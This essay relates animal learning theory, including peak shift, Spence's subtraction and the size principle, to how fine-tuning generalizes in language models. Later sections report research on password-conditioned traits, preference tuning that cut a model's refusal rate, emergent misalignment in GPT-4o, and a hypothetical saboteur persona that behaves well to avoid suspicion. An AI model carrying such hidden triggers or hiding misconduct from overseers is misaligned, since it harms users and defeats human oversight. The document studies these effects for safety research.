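The rule also assumes that the strengths of cues add up. Suppose food follows A alone and B alone, but not the two together. If A and B each have a strength of 1, the pair has a strength of 2, when it should be 0. Animals can nevertheless learn to respond to each cue alone but not to the pair. Pigeons have even solved a version with three colours, in which food followed any single colour or all three together, but no pair.

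Configural theories explain this by assuming that the whole pattern acquires strength, which generalizes to similar patterns. One version measures similarity by squaring the number of shared elements and dividing by the product of the two patterns' sizes, so A and X together have a similarity of 1/2 to X alone. After training with rewarded AX, the response to X is 0.5. Mixing in unrewarded A trials raises it to 0.67. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with equally salient cues, the same trials raise it from 0.5 to 1. Both theories predict that contrast data can strengthen a trait, so Clarke and colleagues' curves alone are not enough to tell which theory is right.

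In the test prompts, Michael's ordinary questions had nothing to do with number lists, yet the model answered most of them in German. The name could therefore trigger German without the number-list task, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts.

Models can also learn to respond to combinations of cues. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to show an undesired trait only when the inoculation prompt came with a password. The trait was much weaker when the password came with an ordinary prompt or the inoculation prompt came without the password. This result does not require a configural theory, since each cue alone could fall short of a threshold that their sum exceeds. The training prompts also stated the condition in words, which is not possible in experiments with pigeons.

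A developer who wants a trait to appear only when two features occur together should therefore include contrast examples with each feature alone. If a trait is meant only for Python requests that use a certain template, and every contrast example is a Python request without the template, training would weaken Python as a cue and strengthen the template. The trait could then appear whenever the template did, even in a request for a poem.

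## Peak shift and its possible counterparts in fine-tuning

Besides strengthening a trait when a marker is present, contrast data might shift the point where the trait is strongest. In animals, this peak shift beyond the rewarded stimulus (S+) is one of the more robust findings about learning. But it depends on the exact shape of the generalization gradient, which nobody has measured well in language models.

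### Hanson's pigeons

Hanson (1959), in *Effects of Discrimination Training on Stimulus Generalization*, repeated Guttman and Kalish's procedure with an added S−, a wavelength at which pecking brought no food. All the pigeons got food for pecking at a disc lit at 550 nm. Four groups also saw an S−, which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm depending on the group. A control group saw only 550 nm.

In the test, the control birds pecked most at 550 nm. The other groups preferred shorter wavelengths, and according to *A step to the left and a jump to the right*, the shift grew as S− came closer to S+. Birds trained with an S− of 560 nm pecked more at 540 nm than at 550 nm. Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, point out that these birds' pecking dropped sharply at 530 nm and below, so they had not simply learned that shorter is better. The birds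 with an S− also pecked faster at their peaks than the control birds did at 550 nm.

Experimenters have since found peak shift in goldfish, chickens, rats, horses, monkeys and people, with stimuli as varied as line angles, faces and locations. It can occur even when the reward does not depend on the animal's response. Weiss (1992), in *Generalization peak shift for autoshaped and operant key pecks*, trained one group of pigeons to peck for food at one of two hues, 528 and 540 nm. A second group got food during one hue whether or not they pecked (classical conditioning), and began to peck at that hue anyway. Every bird in both groups later pecked most at a wavelength beyond S+. In the second group, the peak rates were 33% to 80% higher than those at the training stimuli.

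### Spence's subtraction

Kenneth Spence published an explanation more than 20 years before Hanson's experiment, in *The Differential Response in Animals to Stimuli Varying Within a Single Dimension* (1937). He assumed that training builds up a curve of excitation around S+ and a curve of inhibition around S−, and that an animal responds according to the difference between the two.

Let *x* be a stimulus's distance beyond S+, on the side away from S−, and let *D* be the distance between S+ and S−. If both curves are Gaussian with width *w*, and inhibition has height *h*, the response is

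$$R(x) = e^{-x^2/2w^2} - h\,e^{-(x+D)^2/2w^2}.$$

This example uses a width of 15 nm and an inhibitory height of 0.6, values chosen for convenience rather than measured. With S− 10 nm away, the response at S+ is 1 − 0.48, or 0.52. At 6 nm beyond S+, it is 0.92 − 0.34, or 0.58. Over those 6 nm, excitation falls by only 0.08 because its curve is nearly flat at the top, while inhibition falls by 0.14 because its curve is already steep there. The peak lies about 6 nm beyond S+. With S− 40 nm away, hardly any inhibition reaches S+, and the peak moves by only about 0.6 nm.

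Exponential curves give no shift at all. Beyond S+, their difference is

$$e^{-x/\mu} - h\,e^{-(x+D)/\mu} = e^{-x/\mu}\left(1 - h\,e^{-D/\mu}\right).$$

The bracket doesn't depend on *x*, so inhibition lowers the whole curve on that side by the same factor and leaves the peak at S+. The peak also stays at S+ for every other curve that Shepard's theory can produce, because they all fall fastest at the start. Beyond S+, excitation therefore drops at least as fast as inhibition, which is weaker and centered farther away.

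This makes peak shift relevant to the dispute over the gradient's shape. If subtraction explains peak shift, Hanson's birds must have had curves with rounded tops, which fits the Gaussians that Ghirlanda and Enquist found on dimensions such as wavelength. This does not refute Shepard, because noisy perception could have rounded the curves. But a language model whose gradient really was exponential should show no peak shift.

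Spence's theory has trouble explaining the height of the peak. Subtracting inhibition can only reduce responding, so no stimulus should get a stronger response than S+ gets from a bird never trained with an S−, but Hanson's birds exceeded this limit. Collins's dissertation from the 1970s, *Generalization and Decision Theory*, describes another difficulty. Eliot Hearst measured excitatory and inhibitory curves separately to see whether they would combine to give the curve found after discrimination training. They mostly did, but responding had dropped most at S+ rather than at S−.

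### Correcting errors instead

The alternative is to let the learner adjust its responses until they are right. Take the same Gaussian as the kernel, *K*, and find the combination of curves around S+ and S− that gives a response of exactly 1 at S+ and 0 at S−:

$$f(x) = \frac{K(x) - K(D)\,K(x+D)}{1 - K(D)^2}, \qquad K(d) = e^{-d^2/2w^2}.$$

When S− is 10 nm from S+, *K*(*D*) is 0.80, and the response is 2.79 times the S+ curve minus 2.23 times the S− curve. The response peaks at 1.33, about 8 nm beyond S+. To respond at 0 to S− and still at 1 to S+, the learner has to strengthen everything that distinguishes S+ from S−, and a stimulus slightly beyond S+ has more of it than S+ does.

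The next table applies both illustrative calculations to Hanson's four values of S−. Without an S−, both would give a response of 1 at S+.

| Distance from S+ to S− | Shift, Spence | Height of peak, Spence | Shift, error correction | Height of peak, error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 5.1 nm | 0.47 | 11.4 nm | 2.18 |
| 10 nm | 5.9 nm | 0.58 | 8.1 nm | 1.33 |
| 20 nm | 4.1 nm | 0.80 | 3.0 nm | 1.03 |
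| 40 nm | 0.6 nm | 0.98 | 0.03 nm | 1.00 |

Error correction correctly predicts that the shift grows as S− gets closer to S+. Spence's version fails at 5 nm unless we also assume that a closer S− builds up more inhibition. That is reasonable, since there is more excitation to overcome there, and raising *h* to 0.8 would increase the shift to 8.4 nm. But this assumption effectively adds error correction to Spence's version.

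Neither calculation fits all the evidence. Stevenson (1966) trained pigeons with an S− of 574 nm and tested some of them only with stimuli around S+. Those birds responded most at 538 and 544 nm instead of at the S+ of 550 nm, a shift of 6 to 12 nm. With S− 24 nm from S+, Spence's formula predicts a shift of 3.2 nm and the error-correcting formula predicts 1.7 nm, so either the birds' curves were wider than 15 nm or the explanation is incomplete. The peak of 2.18 in the first row also looks too high, because Ghirlanda and Enquist conclude from their review that peak responding on such dimensions is not much stronger than responding to familiar stimuli.

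Donald Blough had proposed a full model of this kind in 1975, in *Steady State Data and a Quantitative Model of Operant Generalization and Discrimination*. In it, each wavelength activates a row of elements. Activation is strongest in the element tuned to that wavelength and falls off along a Gaussian curve in the others. The elements share one prediction error, as cues do under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The overlap between two of these activation patterns is also a Gaussian function of the distance between them, so our kernel with a width of 15 nm corresponds to patterns about 10.6 nm wide. This overlap is a simple case of the tangent kernel, with one weight for each element.

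### A dimension made of symbols

Wavelength has no obvious counterpart in text, but peak shift also occurs on artificial scales built from separate symbols. *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2017) describes experiments by Wills and Mackintosh that used small abstract icons. In one version, each pattern has 12 icons, with four copies of a central icon, three of each icon one step away and one of each icon two steps away. Moving one step along the scale shifts this distribution by one icon, so adjacent patterns share eight of their 12 icons.

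Suppose a learner gives each kind of icon a weight, responds with the sum of the weights of the icons it sees, and corrects its errors until its response is 1 to S+ and 0 to the adjacent S−. Counting the overlaps gives the following illustrative responses.

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| S− | 0 |
| S+ | 1 |
| One step beyond S+ | 1.44 |
| Two steps beyond S+ | 1.09 |
| Three steps beyond S+ | 0.47 |

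Wills and Mackintosh found peak shift with such patterns in both pigeons and people. Their experiments shuffled the icons' positions on every trial. When Oakeshott kept each icon in a fixed place, pigeons responded most to S+, although the icon counts were the same. The learner in the table ignores position, so it would respond the same way in both cases. A language model's output also depends on the positions of the words in a prompt, so counting the words that two prompts share would be a poor way to predict peak shift.

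### When the peak stays at S+

Herbert Terrace found in 1964 that peak shift depends on how an animal learns the discrimination. He introduced the unrewarded stimulus (S−) early in training, at first dim and brief, and gradually made it brighter and longer. Pigeons trained this way rarely pecked at it and later showed little or no peak shift, while birds that had made many errors during training did show one.

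The error-correcting calculation has trouble explaining this result. Only one combination of the two curves gives 1 at S+ and 0 at S−, so a linear learner that starts from zero reaches that combination whether or not it makes many errors on the way. The dim early versions of S− might explain the difference, since they are extra training stimuli that the calculation leaves out. If they don't, the birds must have learned something from their errors that doesn't show in their final response rates, such as an aversion to S−.

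Very long training can also remove the shift, as in a 1966 experiment cited by the Behaviorist Book Club. With a fixed kernel, we would expect the shift to grow as training continues because, in the example with S− 10 nm away, the learner corrects its average response to S+ and S− nine times faster than the difference between them. A changing kernel could explain why the shift fades instead. If long discrimination training narrowed the kernel from 15 nm to 7.5 nm, the shift would shrink from 8.1 nm to 1.5 nm. Jenkins and Harrison's results with tones also suggested such a change, though for a different reason.

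An S− on each side of S+ should produce no shift, because the two would move the peak in opposite directions. *When time matters* used this arrangement with people and cites an earlier study that found no peak shift with it either. If a developer places contrast data on both sides of the trait data along a scale, the trait's peak should therefore not move.

### Adaptation level and relations

Subtraction and error correction both assume that the learner responds to each stimulus on its own. In adaptation-level theory, the learner judges each stimulus against the average of those it has met. Suppose someone learns to respond to the 4th of 11 light intensities and not to the 2nd. The average is 3, so the person learns to respond to whatever lies one step above average. The test then presents all 11, the average drifts up towards 6, and the strongest response moves up with it. In this account,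 the change in the average produces the shift without any inhibition.

The two accounts disagree when someone learns the reverse, to respond to the 2nd stimulus and not to the 4th. Spence's theory predicts a peak below 2, while adaptation-level theory predicts one at 4.2, a shift *towards* S−. *A step to the left and a jump to the right* reports that Thomas and colleagues ran both conditions with people in 1991 and found shifts to values above 2 in each. Light intensity is a poor dimension for this comparison, because animals often respond more to stronger stimuli anyway. But Bizo and McMahon got a similar result in 2007 by varying how long a red square stayed on a screen. After training with 0.46 seconds as S+ and 0.66 as S−, people responded most to durations in between. The peak moved much less than adaptation-level theory predicted.

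*A step to the left and a jump to the right* also reports its own comparison, with 24 students and 11 durations. In one condition, the 10th duration was S+ and the 8th was S−. Spence's theory predicts a peak above 10, and adaptation-level theory predicts 7.98. The average of the students' response curve was 9.09, which again looks like a small shift towards S−. But the test included only one duration above the 10th, so the average had little room to rise. Over these 11 durations, even a bell curve centred on 10, with a width of two steps, would have an average of about 9.2. The result is therefore weak evidence against Spence. When S+ and S− were swapped, the average was 6.75. The limited range explains that shift less easily, but both theories predict its direction.

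Drift during the test could not explain peak shift in a language model that gets each prompt in a fresh conversation.

The learner may instead pick up the relation between the stimuli, such as "greener than the other one". If so, responding should keep rising, or at least not fall, as stimuli get greener. Hanson's birds did not behave that way, but people who can state the rule usually do.

Livesey and McLaren tried to make the rule hard to find. They taught 32 people to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish one, and put an unrelated task between the colours so that nobody could compare them directly. By the end of training, the participants were right only about 67% of the time. Early in the test, they were most accurate on hues a few steps beyond the training colours and less accurate at the extremes, as in peak shift. Later in the test, their accuracy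 increased with distance from the training colours all the way to the extremes, apparently because they had worked out the rule from the wider range of test colours. A second experiment linked the early peak to people who couldn't say how the training colours differed.

In people, a shifted peak can also result from averaging the responses of individuals who follow different rules. Suppose half of a group goes by similarity and responds with strengths of 1, 0.8 and 0.4 at S+ and at one and two steps beyond it. The other half follows the relation and responds with 0.6, 0.9 and 1. The averages are 0.8, 0.85 and 0.7, so the group peaks one step beyond S+, although no individual does. *Peak shift and rules in human generalization* (2018) tested this idea with hues and found that people's curves closely matched the rules they reported. Averaging can't explain Weiss's result, because every pigeon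 in that experiment had a shifted peak.

Collins looked for mixtures within a single bird by recording the times between pecks. A bird's average rate at a new colour could be low because it pecked slowly throughout, or because it pecked at its usual speed only part of the time. Collins mostly found the second. Peak shift occurred when birds pecked in the trained pattern more often at colours next to S+ than at S+ itself. This makes a pigeon somewhat more like a language model, whose answer to a prompt is usually in German or in English and seldom halfway between. In both cases, the gradient mostly describes how often the trained behaviour occurs.

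### What to expect from a language model

Nobody seems to have tested directly for peak shift in a fine-tuned language model. A test would need prompts that vary along one scale, with the trait trained at one point and contrast data at another. Most experiments on spillover instead compare prompts that differ in kind, such as coding requests and questions about marriage, so they have no scale along which a peak could shift away from S−.

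We can at least adapt the calculation. An unrewarded disc asks a pigeon to do nothing, but a contrast example gives the model a different answer to produce. Suppose training gives German log-odds of +1 over English at S+ and −1 at S−. With a Gaussian kernel, the log-odds at distance *x* beyond S+ are

$$f(x) = \frac{K(x) - K(x+D)}{1 - K(D)}.$$

With the same illustrative width of 15 and distance of 10, the log-odds reach a peak of 1.96 about 10 units beyond S+. The shift is larger than for the pigeon because the learner has to push the log-odds at S− below zero. Features that all the prompts share cancel out, as the chamber did in the example with a tone and silence. Peak shift should still occur with two answers instead of one, since Blough found it in 1973 in pigeons choosing between two responses.

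Counting German answers could miss the effect, though. If training raised the log-odds at S+ to 3, German would appear in 95% of answers there and in 99.7% at the peak. The log-odds at the peak would be nearly double those at S+, but the percentage would be less than five points higher because it is already close to 100% at S+.

Whether a model's kernel has a rounded top depends on how its internal features change along the scale. If each step towards greater formality switched one all-or-none feature off and another on, the overlap between prompts would fall in a straight line from S+, and the peak would not shift. If the features faded in and out gradually, like the activations in Blough's model, the kernel would have a rounded top and the peak should shift. A researcher could check this before fine-tuning by computing the tangent kernel between neighbouring prompts.

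### Rejected answers and the squeezing effect

Language-model training has a closer relative of the S− in one respect. In preference tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a preferred answer, *y*⁺, and a rejected one, *y*⁻. The most common method for learning directly from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

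Here π₀ is the model before this training, π the model during it, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, much as Spence's theory adds excitation and inhibition. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it still decreases if the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 5.

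Ren and Sutherland found that, in practice, running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely, which they attribute to what they call the squeezing effect. To illustrate the effect, suppose a model has four possible answers to a prompt, and training only pushes down the rejected one. With a learning rate of 1 on the answers' scores, the rejected answer's score falls by 0.99, and each other score rises by that answer's current probability.

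| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Preferred answer | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Some other answer | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected answer | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The most likely answer gains probability at the expense of all the others, including the preferred answer. If the rejected answer had been the most likely one, lowering its probability would have helped the preferred answer. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes this loss to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model was already unlikely to give. It argues that DPO does not reduce their influence enough as training proceeds.

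DPO also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, which would outweigh the squeezing in this table. But in longer answers, the upward push on the preferred answer and the downward push on the rejected one act after different preceding words, so they may not balance. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports that the probabilities of both answers decline over time and that the squeezing makes models more likely to repeat themselves.

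Squeezing has little in common with peak shift, because the answer that gains probability is whichever one the model already favoured. That answer could lie on either side of the rejected answer, or the two might not share a scale at all.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found a case where the direction does matter. They use "likelihood displacement" to mean any fall in the probability of preferred answers during such training. To study it in the simplest setting, they asked a model to agree or disagree with statements in a single token, and trained it with DPO on one prompt at a time. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, while that of "Yes" rose sharply.

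Their explanation uses the list of numbers, **W**, by which the model turns its last activations into a score for each token. A training step moves the activations in the direction **W**₊ − **W**₋, the difference between the preferred and the rejected token. The score of any token *z* then changes in proportion to

$$\mathbf{W}_z \cdot (\mathbf{W}_+ - \mathbf{W}_-).$$

Imagine that each token has a single number for how affirmative it is, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is 1, so their scores change by −2 and −3, while the score of "Yes" rises by 2. "No" has gained on "Never", as training demands, but "Yes" has overtaken both. (The lists **W** also change during training, which this example ignores.)

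This looks a good deal like peak shift. The learner moves away from the rejected answer, passes the preferred one, and favours something further along. Similarity also matters in the same way as for Hanson's birds, because displacement is worse when the two answers are more alike. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure this with

$$\text{CHES} = \mathbf{H}_+ \cdot \mathbf{H}_- - \lVert \mathbf{H}_+ \rVert^2,$$

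where **H** is the sum of the model's activations over an answer's tokens. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

However, the example with "Yes" has no peak. The change grows linearly, so a token at 3 would gain more than "Yes", and one at 10 would gain even more. In contrast, Hanson's birds stopped pecking at wavelengths a little beyond the peak. The displacement in the "Yes" example is closer to an animal's response on an intensity dimension, or to a learner that follows a relation.

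### Delta learning

The largest overshoot comes from an experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it already produces. One of its experiments used the number of bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

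| Training | Average number of bold headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Here the answers do lie on a scale, with the preferred one at 3 and the rejected one at 2. Training moved the model far past 3, away from the rejected value, and it learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. Training on the reversed pairs moved it the other way, so the effect depends on the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers.

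An overshoot from 3 to 81 is still hard to compare with a shift from 550 to 540 nm, because the DPO loss always rewards a wider gap between the two answers, whereas error correction stops when S+ reaches its target. In the row for 9 headings, ordinary fine-tuning also overshot, from 9 to 24.6, with no rejected answers, so part of the overshoot may come from the way a model keeps adding headings once it has started.

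Geng and colleagues found much smaller gains in general ability. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while fine-tuning it on its own answers alone lowered the average to 62.7. In larger experiments, once the preferred answers were good enough, the size of the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers affected the result most. Peak shift followed the opposite pattern in Hanson's data, where the smallest difference between S+ and S− moved the peak furthest.

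### Prompts and answers

We can describe a model's behavior with a table that has a row for every prompt and a column for every possible answer. Each cell holds the probability of that answer given that prompt. Peak shift is a pattern within a column, because the experimenter holds the response fixed, such as pecking or answering in German, and measures which stimulus or prompt produces it most. The squeezing effect and likelihood displacement are patterns within a row, where the prompt is fixed and one answer's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls.

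The probabilities in a row must add up to one, so when "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, the other 0.84 had to go to other answers to the same prompt. Columns have no such constraint, and a model could answer every prompt in German or none. It is therefore much less surprising for an answer that was not in the training data to gain probability than for an answer to gain probability on a prompt that was not in the training data.

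Squeezing and peak shift also come from different parts of the one-step rule. Squeezing follows from the error on the training answers and from how a change in the scores redistributes probability. Peak shift would have to come from the tangent kernel between different prompts, which isn't used when comparing answers to a single prompt. Preference tuning might still produce peak shift if the training prompts lay on a scale and the preferred behaviour changed along it. Geng and colleagues counted headings on new prompts, but they averaged over the prompts without ordering them, so their data can't show whether a peak moved.

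## Rules, categories and personas that cut across similarity

A pigeon that has learned to peck at one green also pecks at other greens because they resemble it. A person who notices that the bluer of two greens is always the right answer can apply that rule to turquoise and navy, even though they hardly resemble the original greens. If fine-tuned models learn rules like this, or learn whole categories of behaviour at once, distance from the training data may poorly predict where an update spreads.

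### People who find a rule

After their experiment on two similar greens, Livesey and McLaren ran a larger one and also asked participants what they had noticed. Of 102 students, 74 learned to tell a green from a slightly bluer one well enough to be included. They then classified eight colours, from pure green to greenish blue, six times each without feedback. Finally, they described how the two training colours had differed.

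The 42 participants who described the difference correctly were more accurate on colours further from the training colours, from the start of the test. The other 32 at first did best two steps beyond the training colours and worse at the ends of the range, but this drop had disappeared by the last third of the test. They had no feedback to learn the rule from, but they may have noticed a pattern in their own earlier choices.

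People who could state the rule had also done better in training, so ability could explain the difference between the groups. But it doesn't explain why the curve changed within the group of 32.

*Peak shift and rules in human generalization* sorted people by the rule they reported. Its two experiments used 11 hues between green and blue. On 75% of trials, the middle hue was followed by a snack from a vending machine in one experiment and an electric shock in the other. Half the participants saw only this hue in training. The rest also saw a second hue two steps away (the S−), which was never followed by the snack or shock. The table shows how many of the participants who passed a learning test reported each rule afterwards.

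| Outcome | Training | "The greener (or bluer), the likelier" | "The closer to the trained hue, the likelier" | No relation, or another rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | One hue | 43 | 8 | 22 |
| Snack | With S− | 34 | 11 | 1 |
| Shock | One hue | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| Shock | With S− | 14 | 18 | 1 |

People who reported a relational rule had expectations that rose across the range of hues, while the expectations of those who went by similarity peaked near the trained hue. After training with an S−, the group average in the shock experiment peaked one step beyond the trained hue, but only one of the 18 people who went by similarity showed a clear peak shift individually. In the snack experiment, where relational rules were much more common, the shift in the average was not statistically reliable. Participants reported their rules after the test, so some may have described their ratings instead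 of the reason for them.

The rising curves were steep between the two training hues and fairly flat beyond the trained one, perhaps because people had sorted the colours into "green" and "blue". If so, they had learned a category, and within it a colour's distance from the trained hue no longer mattered much.

Even after training with a single hue, 43 of the 73 people in the snack experiment reported a relational rule, and 35 of those expected the snack more for greener colours. Nothing in training favoured green, but the researchers suggest that people associated it with "go". A language model starts fine-tuning with far more such associations, and any of them could determine which rule it learns when the fine-tuning data fit several.

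### Rules and similarity from one calculation

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* argues that generalizing by rule and generalizing by similarity both result from the same Bayesian calculation. Eight people saw one or more numbers that a computer program accepted and judged which other numbers up to 100 it would accept. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers a middling chance, and numbers like 8 and 17 a slightly higher one. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the chances they gave fell off smoothly a few units beyond the examples.

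In Tenenbaum's model, the learner considers many hypotheses *h* about which numbers belong, including mathematical properties and unbroken ranges. Shepard had assumed that an example merely happens to fall in the consequential region. Tenenbaum assumes instead that the *n* examples *X* are random draws from the set, so a set with |*h*| members produces any particular example with probability 1/|*h*|. Among hypotheses that contain all the examples,

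$$p(h \mid X) \propto \frac{p(h)}{|h|^n}.$$

Under the size principle, smaller sets gain probability, and they gain more with every example. The chance that a new number belongs is the total probability of the hypotheses that contain it.

There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example that fits both hypotheses therefore favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of about 8, and four such examples favour it by a factor of about 4,800. The learner then relies almost entirely on one hypothesis and seems to follow a rule. After the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, many overlapping ranges of similar size fit best, and averaging over them gives a gradient.

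The same principle makes generalization depend on how the examples are spread. Suppose prompts vary along a long scale, and the learner assumes that the trait belongs to one unbroken stretch of it. The examples span a range *r*. A stretch that extends *s* below them and *t* above them has length *r* + *s* + *t*. If the learner starts with no idea of the stretch's scale, which means a prior proportional to one over its length, the probability that it reaches at least *d* beyond the highest example is

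$$P(d) = \frac{\int_d^\infty\!\int_0^\infty (r+s+t)^{-(n+1)}\,ds\,dt}{\int_0^\infty\!\int_0^\infty (r+s+t)^{-(n+1)}\,ds\,dt} = \left(\frac{r}{r+d}\right)^{n-1}.$$

| Examples | Chance that the trait extends 10 further | Chance that it extends 40 further |
|---|---|---|
| 48, 50 and 52 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 30, 50 and 70 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Twelve, spread from 30 to 70 | 0.09 | 0.0005 |

Three examples close together suggest a narrow stretch, while three scattered examples suggest a wide one. Adding nine more within the same range narrows generalization again, because a wide stretch would probably have produced an example outside that range by then. Under the one-step rule, extra examples tend to have the opposite effect, because each additional trait example that has a positive kernel with a distant prompt pushes that prompt further towards the trait.

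Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91% of the variance in the number judgements. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, and one that always chose the smallest set for 47%. The sample was only eight people, but the model did even better in an experiment where people learned new words from photographs.

The principle also predicts that a property shared by few things should count for more when people judge similarity. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, tested this on 32 sets of words and five sets of photographs. They estimated each property's weight from people's similarity ratings, then correlated the logarithm of the weight with the logarithm of the number of items that had the property. The correlation was negative in all but one set, averaging −0.43 and −0.63 in two groups of word sets and about −0.42 for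 photographs. These results support the direction of the effect decently, but its strength varied a lot even between nearly identical sets. The perfect correlation for one set of fish isn't evidence, because it was calculated from only two properties and two points always lie on a line.

GPT-4o became broadly misaligned in Betley and colleagues' experiment, although the size principle, applied to the prompts, predicts almost no spillover. Even if coding requests made up half of all prompts, 6,000 examples that all happened to be coding requests would favour "harmful in code" over "harmful everywhere" by a factor of 2⁶⁰⁰⁰.

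The likely reason is that the fine-tuning loss scores only the response, given the prompt. A hypothesis doesn't get a lower loss for explaining why every prompt was about code. "Harmful in code" and "harmful everywhere" predict the same responses to the training prompts, so they get the same loss, and the model learns whichever is easier to reach. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that the broad solution was easier to reach, at least for bad medical advice. Keeping the fine-tuning prompts within a narrow range therefore doesn't guarantee that the trait will stay within it. The responses can still be evidence for one hypothesis over another, if they are more probable under it.

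### Thirty-eight states

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a language model that learned to use archaic bird names and then also stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Using the same kind of data, Clarke and colleagues found that examples with modern names could tie the 19th-century persona to users called Michael.

The number of states is far from birds in wording and topic, but "38 states" is close to the archaic names when answers are arranged by the period in which someone might have written them. Measured by period, the update has hardly spread.

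This preserves the idea of a gradient, but only if the distance measure takes the answers into account. The question "How many states are there?" belongs to no particular period, so a measure that compares only prompts can't connect it to archaic bird names. The one-step rule does better because it also compares how training affects the answers, here "38" and an archaic bird name. If the same weight changes make both answers more probable, training on one raises the probability of the other.

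To turn the period explanation into a prediction, a researcher would have to find the period dimension in the model's activations before fine-tuning, for instance by training a classifier to date ordinary texts. The researcher would then have to show that answers spread along that dimension. The number of US states can be used to test this, since it was 26 in 1840, 33 in 1860, 38 in 1880 and 45 in 1900. If the model represents period as an ordered dimension, training on usage typical of 1840 should lead to answers near 26, and training on usage from 1900 to answers near 45. If the model has only a general category of old-fashioned speech, the answers should be about the same in both cases.

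### The persona account

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain such results differently. They define a persona as a character that a language model can simulate, with its own traits and ways of talking. Models learn many personas in pretraining, because predicting a novel or a forum discussion requires predicting the people in it. Later training refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. To predict how training on an example will generalize, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the example's response to its prompt, because the training makes the assistant more like that character.

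We can write this as a Bayesian update over characters *c*:

$$p(c \mid x, y) \propto p(c)\; p(y \mid x, c).$$

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the update works. Suppose that a careful assistant writes insecure code in response to 1% of ordinary coding requests, a careless programmer 20% and a saboteur 50%. Suppose also that all three comply equally often when a user asks for insecure code to teach a class.

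| Character | Before training | After one insecure answer | After five | After five that the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 98% | 64% | 0% | 98% |
| Careless programmer | 1.5% | 20% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Saboteur | 0.5% | 16% | 97% | 0.5% |

The saboteur starts out least likely but soon becomes the most likely, and a saboteur might well give harmful answers about marriage or money too. In the last column, the same code is no evidence about who wrote it. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompts this way, and the explanation also fits Betley and colleagues' classroom control. It accounts for why secure code had no such effect, which distance between prompts cannot explain.

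Real fine-tuning gives less decisive results than those in the table. After 6,000 examples, a literal Bayesian would be certain that the character is the saboteur, but most of GPT-4o's answers to the open questions were still not misaligned. A saboteur could behave well most of the time to avoid suspicion, so the account is hard to refute unless someone specifies beforehand how often each character misbehaves.

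### Looking for the persona inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on pretraining text, then compared the features before and after fine-tuning the model on insecure code or bad advice.

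The researchers selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had increased most on their test questions. They then added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model, a technique called steering, and checked whether its answers became harmful. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on text by morally questionable characters, so they called it the toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features with strong effects were related to sarcasm.

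Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthens these features because they make the bad answers more probable, which lowers the loss. The features also affect many other answers, so the harm spreads. Reinforcement learning produced the same kind of spread in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. This training gives the model a score for each answer instead of a text to copy. A score carries very little information, which suggests that training drew on something the model already had. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

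In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues traced the features back to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Pretraining a model without such stories would test whether they are the source.

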